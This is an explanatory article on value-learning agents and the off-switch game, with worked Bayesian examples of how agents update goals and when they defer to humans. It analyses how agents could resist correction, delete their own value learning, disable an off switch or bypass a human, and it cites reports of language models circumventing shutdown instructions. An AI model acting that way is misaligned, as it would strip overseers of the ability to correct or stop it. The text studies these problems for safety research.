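# Value-learning agents: a fixed meta-goal with changing object-level goals

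## What stays fixed and what changes in an agent that learns values

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which a system learns what goal to pursue instead of having its designers specify it. Such a system, called a value learner, starts with several possible goals and a probability for each, treats some of what it observes (what people do, say or choose) as evidence about which one is right, and acts on its current estimate. Its object-level goal is the goal it acts on at a given moment, which may be a weighted mixture of several. Its meta-goal is the standing instruction to pursue whichever goal the evidence supports, for example "satisfy this person's preferences, whatever they are".

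A value-learning agent's agenda can reasonably be called either fixed or open. Its conduct can reverse when new evidence arrives, and its designers may not know what it will be aiming at a year from now, yet nobody has rewritten its instructions. Explaining this further requires a little probability theory and a look at which parts of the design change.

### Why designers leave the goal open

The usual reason for having an agent learn its goals is that people are bad at writing them down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer. That task doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. A system intelligent enough to find a cure could work out that its designers didn't want it to do these things, but it would still have no reason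 to act on that knowledge. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraceptives.

Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then building a more intelligent one to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares points out that the easiest way to get a high score is to make a vast number of animatronic dolls with happy expressions, and Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. If the designers forbid dolls, the system may drug people, and if they then forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain. The system is still maximising the same score, which contains no information about whatever the designers forgot to mention.

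Programmers train a system to recognise cats from examples rather than writing down by hand what a cat looks like. Soares considers the same indirect approach for values, in which labelled examples, or a model of what the operators want, would adjust how the system rates outcomes.

### A drone with two possible goals

In the online essay *Value learners & wireheading*, a drone must bring a sandwich to a customer but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. The essay gives no numbers, but a few made-up ones are enough to introduce the tools used throughout the subject.

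A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better. The drone has two candidate utility functions. U-home gives 1 if the sandwich arrives at the customer's home and 0 if it arrives at the office, and U-work does the reverse. Before take-off, the drone assigns a probability of 0.6 to U-home and 0.4 to U-work, which is its prior. To choose a flight, it computes the expected utility of each, which is the average of the two candidates' scores weighted by their probabilities. Flying home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and flying to the office has 0.4, so the drone sets off for the customer's home.

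On the way it passes the office car park and sees the customer's car. Suppose the car stands there 90% of the time when the customer is at work, and 20% of the time when the customer is at home (some evenings they leave it and take the train). Bayes' rule turns this into new probabilities. Multiply each candidate's prior by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were right, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

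P(work | car) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The updated probabilities, called posteriors, are now 0.75 for the office and 0.25 for home, so the drone turns round. If the parking space had been empty, the posterior for home would have risen to about 0.92 and the drone would have flown on. The drone's destination has changed, but its program, its two candidates and its way of weighing them have stayed the same since take-off.

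### The general formula

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gave this behaviour a general form. Dewey wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent's goal is to maximise a reward signal. He argued that because people want something else from the agent, its actions will often conflict with their goals. His value learners can in principle learn and maximise any utility function, provided that someone specifies what counts as evidence about it.

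*Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates the contrast with an AI whose owner occasionally calls its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable.

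In slightly simplified notation, the rule in Dewey's paper is this:

chosen action = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | past, a) · [ Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h) ]

Here h is a complete history, everything the agent has done and observed from its start up to some distant final moment. "Argmaxₐ" picks the action a that makes the rest of the line largest. For each action, the agent considers every history that could follow. It scores each history with every candidate utility function U, weights each score by the probability that U would have given all the evidence in that history, and adds up the weighted scores. It then multiplies this sum by the probability of the history, given the past and the action, and adds the results for all the histories. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

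The words "at the end of that history" carry more than they seem to. Suppose that the drone has not yet seen the car park and that going to look costs 0.05. It expects to see the car with probability 0.48, in which case it will deliver to the office and score 0.75. With probability 0.52 it will find an empty space, deliver to the house and score about 0.92. The average is 0.84, or 0.79 after the cost, against 0.60 for flying straight home. So the drone looks. The gain is an ordinary case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines this as the difference between what the best decisions achieve with the information and what they achieve without it. In the standard models the value is never negative, and it is zero when the information could not change any decision. (Those models do assume that the agent places no value on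 knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and that other agents cannot read its mind.)

Suppose the drone instead scores the same plan by its current weights, which value a sandwich at home at 0.6 and one at the office at 0.4, whatever it may see on the way. If it looks, it will end up at the house 52% of the time and at the office 48% of the time, for an average of 0.504. Going straight to the house scores 0.6, so looking seems harmful even if it takes no time or energy. The essay's drone starts with equal weights, so looking merely seems useless to it. Learning seems harmful whenever the prior favors one place and the evidence could be strong enough to overturn that preference. To learn willingly, an agent therefore has to judge its plans by the goal it will have after learning.

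We can calculate the bracketed part of the formula for each way the delivery could go, ignoring the loss from the detour.

| What the drone sees | Score if it delivers to the house | Score if it delivers to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it does not look) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The car | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| An empty space | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Anyone who knew the prior and the two percentages for the car could fill in this table before take-off. What the drone learns determines which row applies, but doesn't change any entry. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point mathematically. If utility depends on the history, then a utility function that changes with the history is still a single utility function over histories. In that sense Dewey's agent is an ordinary maximiser with a single permanent goal.

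The observation is correct, but we can conclude little from it, because any behaviour that follows a rule fits some fixed function of the history. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent kept to the rule and 0 to all the others. The agent is then "maximising" that function, whatever the rule is. So a permanent function over histories is compatible with almost any conduct, including conduct that most people would call open-minded.

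The table also shows that the drone cannot plan to become more convinced of one goal than it already is, which matters more in practice. Before it looks, its average expected probability for U-work is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.08, which is still 0.40. According to the essay, this property holds as long as the probabilities over utility functions are well-behaved, and it is useful for safety only if people understand and trust the resulting overall function.

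No physical machine could run the formula, since it sums over every possible future, and approximations can lose its good behaviour. The essay argues that an agent that looks only N steps ahead will have a reason to rewrite itself so that at the next step it looks only N−1 ahead, then N−2, because by its current values, anything its later self does for the sake of more distant events is wasted. The discussion under the essay gives the example of a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due after that. He realises that in two years he will be worrying about the repayment, so his best plan includes a way to stop himself from worrying. Many simple approximations are "sticky" in this way, because an agent using one would see any later change as a corruption of its values. Such an agent may resist changes that an agent running the full formula would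 have welcomed.

### The sealed envelope

In his book, Bostrom describes how an agent could hold a goal without knowing its content. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the final goal of realising those values as fully as it can. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake; an instrumental goal, like money for most people, serves some other goal. The AI can study the person who wrote the paper and guess what it says, though its guesses and its confidence in them will vary. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that "learning does not change the goal", only the AI's beliefs about it.

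Petersen adds that such an AI would have little incentive to harm people while it was still guessing, because it would find it fairly probable that harming them violates whatever is on the paper. That seems right if the AI starts with sensible probabilities. An AI that thought the envelope most likely contained a request for paperclips would have less reason to be careful, so its caution depends more on its starting probabilities than on the goal being hidden in an envelope.

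Bostrom's version of a value learner adapts the 2011 formula. In Petersen's description, it might be 3% confident that U₁ is the right utility function, 17% confident in U₂, and so on down a long list, and for now it acts on the mixture 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ + … . A background standard, the value criterion, determines which function is "right". In the thought experiment, the criterion is agreement with the paper in the envelope. A more practical criterion would be whatever humans would find most rewarding, which the agent has to infer from their behavior. Bostrom concedes that this kind of design keeps an unchanging final goal. Petersen's paper starts from the worry that no system could learn a truly final goal.

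How much of this is a choice of words? The drone could equally well have had a single utility function, "sandwich reaches customer", together with an uncertain belief about where the customer is. It would have made exactly the same flights, and the essay that introduces the example admits that value learning is a needlessly indirect way to describe it. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, gives a stranger case that has the same structure. An agent's "meta-utility function" values a piece of cake at 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 in worlds where it was the other way around. One can describe this agent as having two possible goals, or as having one goal that depends on a fact of history. Either way it has a motive to look into the assassination. (Strictly, it has one only if some decision turns on the answer: if the alternative to cake is a pie worth 9, the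 history matters, and if the pie is worth 5, it does not.)

The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, so the agent's behaviour cannot show which is correct. Distinguishing a changing object-level goal from a fixed meta-goal accounts for both what changes and what stays the same, but it does not specify how much of the design is fixed.

### Four places where an agenda can be fixed

Several components of the formula could each be rigid or flexible, and "fixed agenda" means something different for each of them.

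A value learner's current object-level goal is the mixture of candidate goals it acts on now, and this is open to change almost by definition. Someone who saw only the drone's flight path would conclude that its intended destination for the sandwich had changed. The object-level goal would be fixed only if the posterior settled so heavily on one candidate that no evidence the agent is likely to meet would shift it. An agent can reach that state through learning, but its designers did not build it in.

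The candidate set contains every goal to which the agent gives a nonzero probability, and the formula cannot add to it. Suppose the customer has gone to the gym, a possibility to which the drone gave a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no amount of evidence can raise it above zero. After finding nobody at the office or the house, the drone will still divide its confidence between the two. Such an agent can only ever pursue goals that were in the set from the beginning, or mixtures of them. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 21* asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool of utility functions that includes an adequate one, and there is no good general answer. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* observes that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, which makes it hard to know whether a given pool contains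 them.

An agent can fail to learn the intended goal even when that goal is among the candidates it considers. Soares imagines training data in which happy people are rated high and people in pointless suffering are rated low. "Make people happy" fits these data, but so does "make human-shaped things that proclaim happiness", which is the simpler generalisation. He recalls the old story of a program trained to recognise photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to detect brightness instead. Soares suggests a system that notices when its data don't distinguish between candidate goals and asks its operators about the ambiguity. He adds that such a system might spend a week asking about irrelevant details, such as wind patterns, before asking whether the happy things need brains.

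A further difficulty is that keeping the text of a candidate goal fixed does not fix what its terms refer to. In another of Soares's examples, programmers teach a system to make diamond, defining diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then develops a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The text of its goal is unchanged, but the goal may no longer refer to anything in the system's picture of the world, in which case it would be indifferent between nearly all outcomes.

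The human model is the assumption about how people with a given preference behave. In the drone, it is two figures, 90% and 20%. If the customer has lent the car to a colleague, the drone will apply Bayes' rule correctly and still fly to the wrong place. Soares describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which the designers label part of the system's world model as the "model of the operator" and specify rules for extracting preferences from it. The operator's observed satisfaction is not enough to identify those preferences. He imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. In both cases it reports that all is well. An operator who trusts the report might prefer what they observe in the second case, though hardly anyone would prefer it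 if they knew the facts.

The human model also affects whether the agent treats the owner's word "friendly" as evidence about its goal or as the goal itself. One participant in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion objected that a machine cannot tell the label from the truth behind it, so forcing the owner to say the word is a valid generalisation from the training data. Another replied that the problem disappears if the machine already treats the label as a consequence of the thing it cares about. Both seem to be right, since a correct human model would solve the problem, but training on labels alone does not guarantee one. Designers can make the agent more flexible by giving it several human models with a probability for each. They then have to fix those probabilities and what counts as evidence between the models, so some assumption about people always stays fixed.

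The remaining layer is the rule for choosing actions. Dewey's agent maximises the weighted average over all its candidates. Suppose the drone could also use a locker halfway between house and office, worth 0.7 under either candidate because the customer gets the sandwich late. At the starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the averaging rule picks the locker, while a rule that acts on the single most probable goal sends the drone to the house. In a proposal quoted in the reading-group notes, Paul Christiano drops goals over outcomes. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Later work on assistance games, in which human and machine share a reward function that only the human knows, keeps expected utility and derives a reason for the machine to defer to the human. Two agents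 with the same candidates and the same evidence can therefore behave differently, and people who call a value learner's agenda fixed often mean this rule.

### Why an agent would protect its final goal

Bostrom's 2012 paper explains why it matters which of these components are fixed. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and expects it in agents with almost any final goal. The argument does not cover instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises all the time. Bostrom also lists exceptions for final goals. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it, or drop part of its utility function because that part is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage it takes up. Hibbard reports that a 2009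 analysis by Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion, that agents able to rewrite their own code would not choose to change their utility function in any way incompatible with their current one.

How a value learner behaves depends on which of its goals is final. Suppose the final goal is its current object-level goal. Soares describes a system that currently rates animatronic dolls highly. It predicts that further training data will lower this rating and lead it to make fewer dolls, and that it could prevent this by deleting the part of itself that learns values. Deletion is the better plan by its current ratings, and nothing in its design makes it value its ability to learn. The drone that scored a free look at 0.504 against 0.60 is a small example of the same problem. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when, for some types of agent, present values interfere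 with learning new ones, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids the interference.

If the meta-goal is the final one, as in Dewey's formula and with the envelope, this resistance goes away. The agent has no object-level goal to protect, and evidence helps it do what it is already trying to do. But goal-content integrity then applies one level up, to the candidate set, the human model and the rule for choosing. Suppose the drone has seen the car and is on its way to the office when an engineer discovers that the customer lent the car to a colleague for the whole week, so its presence means nothing. She wants to replace the figures of 90% and 20%. After the repair, the drone would go back to its prior and fly to the house, which scores 0.25 under its present table, against 0.75 for carrying on to the office. The drone therefore has a reason to refuse the correction, even though it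 willingly learned from seeing the car.

Soares calls a system "corrigible" if it does not resist its operators' corrections, and wrote in 2015 that no complete proposal for one existed. The drone can learn from the engineer's discovery, as it did from the car, only if its designers listed a message from her as evidence about the customer. Otherwise, her message does not change the table.

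## The off-switch game: uncertainty as a reason to defer

The drone had a reason to refuse the engineer's correction because it did not count her as a source of evidence. In 2016 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a design in which the machine treats the human's actions, including an attempt to switch it off, as evidence about the goal. This is probably the best case for calling a value learner's agenda open, because such a machine will sometimes let a person overrule its best estimate.

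### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a member of the Berkeley group, presented the idea to a general audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate his three principles roughly as follows:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
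2. At the start, the robot is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The first principle is a constant objective that nothing the robot learns can replace, so it is a meta-goal in the sense of the previous section. The second principle requires a prior over a set of candidate preferences, and the third requires a human model to turn behaviour into evidence. Russell's robot therefore has the same fixed parts as Dewey's agent, but differs in that a human takes part in the decisions.

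The assistance games mentioned earlier formalize this arrangement. The human and the assistant share a reward that depends on both their actions and on the human's preferences, which only she knows. In the version that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses, the human's strategy is a rule that maps her preference to an action, and the assistant's strategy maps the human action it has seen to an action of its own.

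The first games of this kind were called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their normal behavior. In CIRL, the person also benefits from being understood, so they have a reason to teach. For example, someone who drinks their coffee black might push the milk away to show their preference, instead of just ignoring it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that solutions with a teaching human can be substantially more efficient than methods based on imitation.

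### Act, switch off or wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of control to a single decision. A robot considering an action can take it immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the value of the action to the human, on a scale where switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Acting is worth the average of U under that distribution, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The robot then gets U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones:

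value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. It improves on acting by the expected harm that the human prevents, and on switching off by the expected benefit of the actions she allows.

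Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. At p = 0.6, acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working, even though it has no rule about off switches and thinks the action is more likely good than bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero. Waiting is still better for a very confident robot, but by a smaller margin. At p = 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9. If the human's time and annoyance subtract even 0.5 from the payoff of asking, the robot will stop asking once p passes 0.95. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will always avoid supervision, even by a perfectly rational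 human. In their model the human sends the messages, and they advise her not to assign a penalty to messaging the robot if she values her supervisory role.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only if it can learn more about its reward. If it can't, it will behave exactly as though its average estimate were the truth. For example, the robot at p = 0.6 acts if it doesn't have the option of waiting.

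The robot must also believe that the human has reasons for what she does. Suppose it believes instead that the switch goes off at random, letting the action through with probability q whatever U is. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot can treat a button press as evidence about U only because of its model of the human, which is one of the fixed parts of the design.

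### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human err with probability e, independently of whether the action is good. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Acting is still worth 10(2p − 1). The robot prefers waiting to acting when p − e is greater than 2p − 1, that is, when p is below 1 − e. It prefers waiting to switching itself off when p is above e. With a human who errs one time in ten, this gives:

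| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Wait | Switch off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | −0.5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Act or wait |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | Act |

The robot defers to the human until p, the probability that acting is right, exceeds 1 − e, the probability that the human's verdict is right. Because p usually rises with evidence, a robot that defers now may later stop deferring.

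Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. If the robot at p = 0.6 hears a refusal, its probability that the action is good drops to about 0.14, so it has reason to stop. At p = 0.95, a refusal lowers the probability only to about 0.68, so the robot would conclude that the human had probably made a mistake and would have no reason to defer to her.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If a bad action loses 100 and a good one still gains 10, the robot will wait until p reaches about 0.989, with the same fallible human. The robot is therefore most willing to wait where it expects mistakes to be most harmful. This gives a designer some reassurance, but it may be misplaced if the reward formula is wrong, because the robot measures harm by its own candidate goals.

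In the original paper the human's errors are not independent of the stakes. She is "noisily rational", which means that she errs more often when less is at stake, and she allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 5, she would misjudge an action worth −10 about 12% of the time and an action worth −1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait (the value of waiting minus that of the better alternative) works out as

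Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, so E[π′] is a rough measure of her rationality. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. The second is the expected loss if her interventions had nothing to do with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate a negative result with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

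A designer might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but the robot will then produce less value. In the table above, if the evidence supports p = 0.95 but the robot is programmed to keep p at 0.6, it will wait and earn 8.5 on average instead of 9. If it is programmed to keep p at 0.05, it will switch itself off and earn nothing. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and forcing it to defer more caused a larger loss of value when it had more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

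"The Off-Switch Game" points out another limitation of its model, which is that the human at the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch first, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

### Learning while helping

Many systems learn from people in two stages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual example, people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices, then further training adjusts the system to score well on that model. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance is better than this kind of reward learning. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument that, in assistance, a single policy both learns the reward and chooses actions,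 which allows behaviour such as teaching and active learning.

A household robot is packing a suitcase and does not know whether its owner is going skiing or to the beach. The owner needs a toothbrush either way, so the robot can pack that first and ask about the destination only when it reaches the coats. It has no reason to ask which ski resort, because the answer would not change what it packs. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) credits Shah and colleagues with this advantage: an assistant that learns as it works can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. A two-stage system has to decide what to ask before it knows which decisions it will face. Once its reward model is frozen, it can still be uncertain about the owner's wishes, but it cannot act on that uncertainty by waiting for an answer.

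This is a good argument for keeping the learning going, although the assistant's advantage depends on understanding the person. According to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, Shah and colleagues, like the earlier work on CIRL, assume that the assistant already knows everything that determines the person's behaviour, including any biases, except the reward function. Hadfield-Menell gives an example of severe dependence, in which a robot chooses among slot machines for a person who does not know at first which pays best. The pair can learn as well as possible if they share a code that lets the person use their actions purely as messages, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes those messages differently from how the person intended.

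### Neth's objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem depends on three assumptions that real machines may not satisfy: the robot maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and has perfect access to the human's actual preferences.

The first two matter because the off-switch result depends on the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that this value is never negative assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update correctly. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because the evidence could be misleading. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may do the same. Designers might want either kind of agent, since many people are cautious in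 these ways themselves. Exact Bayesian calculation is intractable in general, and an advanced machine would know that its own updating could go wrong. Any chance of that, however small, means there is some decision in which it should turn down free information.

These points weaken the case for deferring in the original game less than they may seem to. If the human knows U and never errs, waiting gives the robot at least as much utility as acting or switching itself off, whatever U is. A robot that considers only the worst case should therefore also wait. So should one that distrusts its own updating, as long as the human's decision takes effect without depending on the robot's beliefs. Neth accepts in a footnote that the strength of the objection depends on whether the human's answer takes effect automatically.

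The third assumption is the more serious problem. A personal assistant, Rob, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90% chance that the value is positive, with an average of 45, and a 10% chance that it is negative, with an average of −5. If Alice's answer always reflects her preference, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks.

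Now let her answer be misleading with probability ε. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The earlier rule, "wait while p is below 1 − e", would have allowed errors of up to 10% at p = 0.9, but it assumed equal stakes. Here a wrong refusal leaves Alice worse off by 45 on average, and a wrong approval by 5. If the error rate is above zero, Rob will book without asking once he is confident enough.

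Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer. With ε = 0.02, listening and then deciding for itself is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book regardless of what she says. Deferring is worth slightly less, because Rob then has to do as she says. An agent can therefore be willing to learn about someone's preferences and still refuse to let that person decide.

Neth agrees that Rob's reasoning for not deferring to an unreliable answer looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable. But designers turned to uncertain robots because they could not write down the correct reward function, and a correct prior over preferences is presumably as hard to write down. Once answers can mislead, a robot with a strange prior may ignore them. It might be sure enough of a plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking, even though the plan turns the sky permanently orange.

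Benavoli and colleagues answer criticisms that closely match these. To address the criticism that updating is intractable, they simulated 1,000 games, in each of which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. Three that kept an approximate measure of their uncertainty made broadly similar decisions to one another, and they conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty. They also show that the human in their game has no incentive to lie to a robot that is working for her. This result covers strategic lies, but not errors caused by a bad microphone or self-deception, which can occur without any incentive. They accept that how an agent should keep updating over time is an open problem.

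The two papers disagree less than they seem to about imperfect access to preferences. Benavoli and colleagues include human error in their model and find that with an error-prone human and an uncertain robot, waiting is best only if its calculated value exceeds that of the alternatives. In Neth's hotel example, it does not. Neither paper shows that the robot will always defer in that situation. Russell hoped for "provably beneficial" machines, and Neth objects that a machine that only usually defers does not meet that standard.

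### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption while keeping the shared reward and the perfectly rational human. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, each with probability one half, and only she knows which. Her assistant obtains code for the job that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which kind it has. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

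| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person cannot tell whether the code is legacy or modern. She refuses on version 1.0, because the possible crash outweighs the possible benefit, and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. She can then infer from a request for permission that the code is modern, so she still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, which is higher than with any other pair of strategies.

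Bypassing the human is therefore part of the best joint plan, even though she is rational and both players want the same thing. If either player knows everything the other knows, that player can make all the decisions. When each has some private knowledge, the assistant can end up deferring less even though the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the best plan has the assistant wait less often, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

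Letting the two talk solves the problem if the assistant can communicate everything it has seen. The person can then pick out the two good combinations in the table, for an average of 2, and the assistant can always defer. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant always waits, but adding one more possible message brings the probability that it waits as close to zero as one likes. They also consider a person who draws no conclusion from the fact that the assistant has asked. Giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant could have a reason to prefer that she know less.

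In every one of these games with a fully rational person, the optimal plan is best for her, even where the assistant bypasses her. These games count against the idea that a well-designed assistant will always leave the decision to the human, but they do not show the assistant working against her interests. The danger arises outside the game, where someone who sees an assistant run code without asking cannot tell whether it is following a good joint plan or has the wrong goal. Benavoli and colleagues trace the difficulty to letting the machine form its own beliefs about the world while it infers only the human's tastes, so people and machines with the same tastes may still choose differently. They suggest treating this as a problem about several agents with different beliefs, and leave the solution to future work.

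### Preferences that cannot be ranked

Benavoli and colleagues raise a problem about what counts as a human error. They prove again, this time for a robot that learns from a person's stated preferences, that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to an error-prone human. They then show how a rational person can look error-prone.

Suppose someone is choosing between her current flat and a new one. The new flat scores 8 for convenience and 3 for space, and her current flat scores 4 and 6. She has no settled exchange rate between the two qualities, so neither flat is better overall. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, she might give each quality half the weight and prefer the new flat by 5.5 to 5. The next day she might give convenience 40% and prefer her current flat by 5.2 to 5. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will record at least one of these answers as a mistake.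 If it estimates that she errs 30% of the time, then by the threshold above it will stop deferring to her at p = 0.7, when it might otherwise have waited until it was almost certain.

People who rate answers to train language models usually have to pick one of two, which the paper describes as a flaw in current alignment methods. It proposes letting the person say that she cannot compare the options, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. If she is rational, deferring is then never worse than the alternatives on all of her utility functions together. This result is weaker than the original theorem because the robot will often find its options incomparable too. According to the paper, the extra uncertainty should make the robot defer more often.

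Benavoli and colleagues propose a safeguard for the off switch in addition to uncertainty. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a task. (Neth points out that nothing in the architecture of such models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these theorems.) A designer could give the robot a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction, but no finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. For example, three tasks worth 40 each would outweigh a bonus of 100. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot compares its options first by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the value of the tasks only to break ties. The robot learns the person's preferences about the tasks from data, but the designers set the priority of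 the shutdown instruction themselves, and nothing the robot learns about the tasks can outweigh it.

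## A supervised robot: how uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates

The off-switch game lasts for a single decision, and the robot is already uncertain when it starts. A robot that works for someone for months keeps learning about her, largely from what she tells it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns its owner's preferences from her orders, decides whether to follow each one, and obeys less as it learns more.

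### Orders as evidence

At each step the owner orders an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. They share a reward, a weighted sum of the action's features. If the robot makes coffee, the features could be strength, temperature and waiting time, and the weights express how much the owner cares about each. Only the owner knows the weights. As in the off-switch game, she is noisily rational. She gives an order with probability proportional to exp(value/β), so a larger β means more mistakes. Most of the paper uses a simplified version in which the robot's action doesn't affect its later choices, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

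Milli and colleagues measure obedience, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage, the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero by definition, so any gain has to come from disobeying.

Their first theorem concerns a robot that averages the weights over its posterior and takes the action that scores best on that average. At every step, its expected advantage over following the order is at least zero, because following the order is one of its options and it picks the option with the highest expected reward. This robot behaves like a blindly obedient one only if the owner never makes mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that the theorem requires the robot's posterior to be correct.

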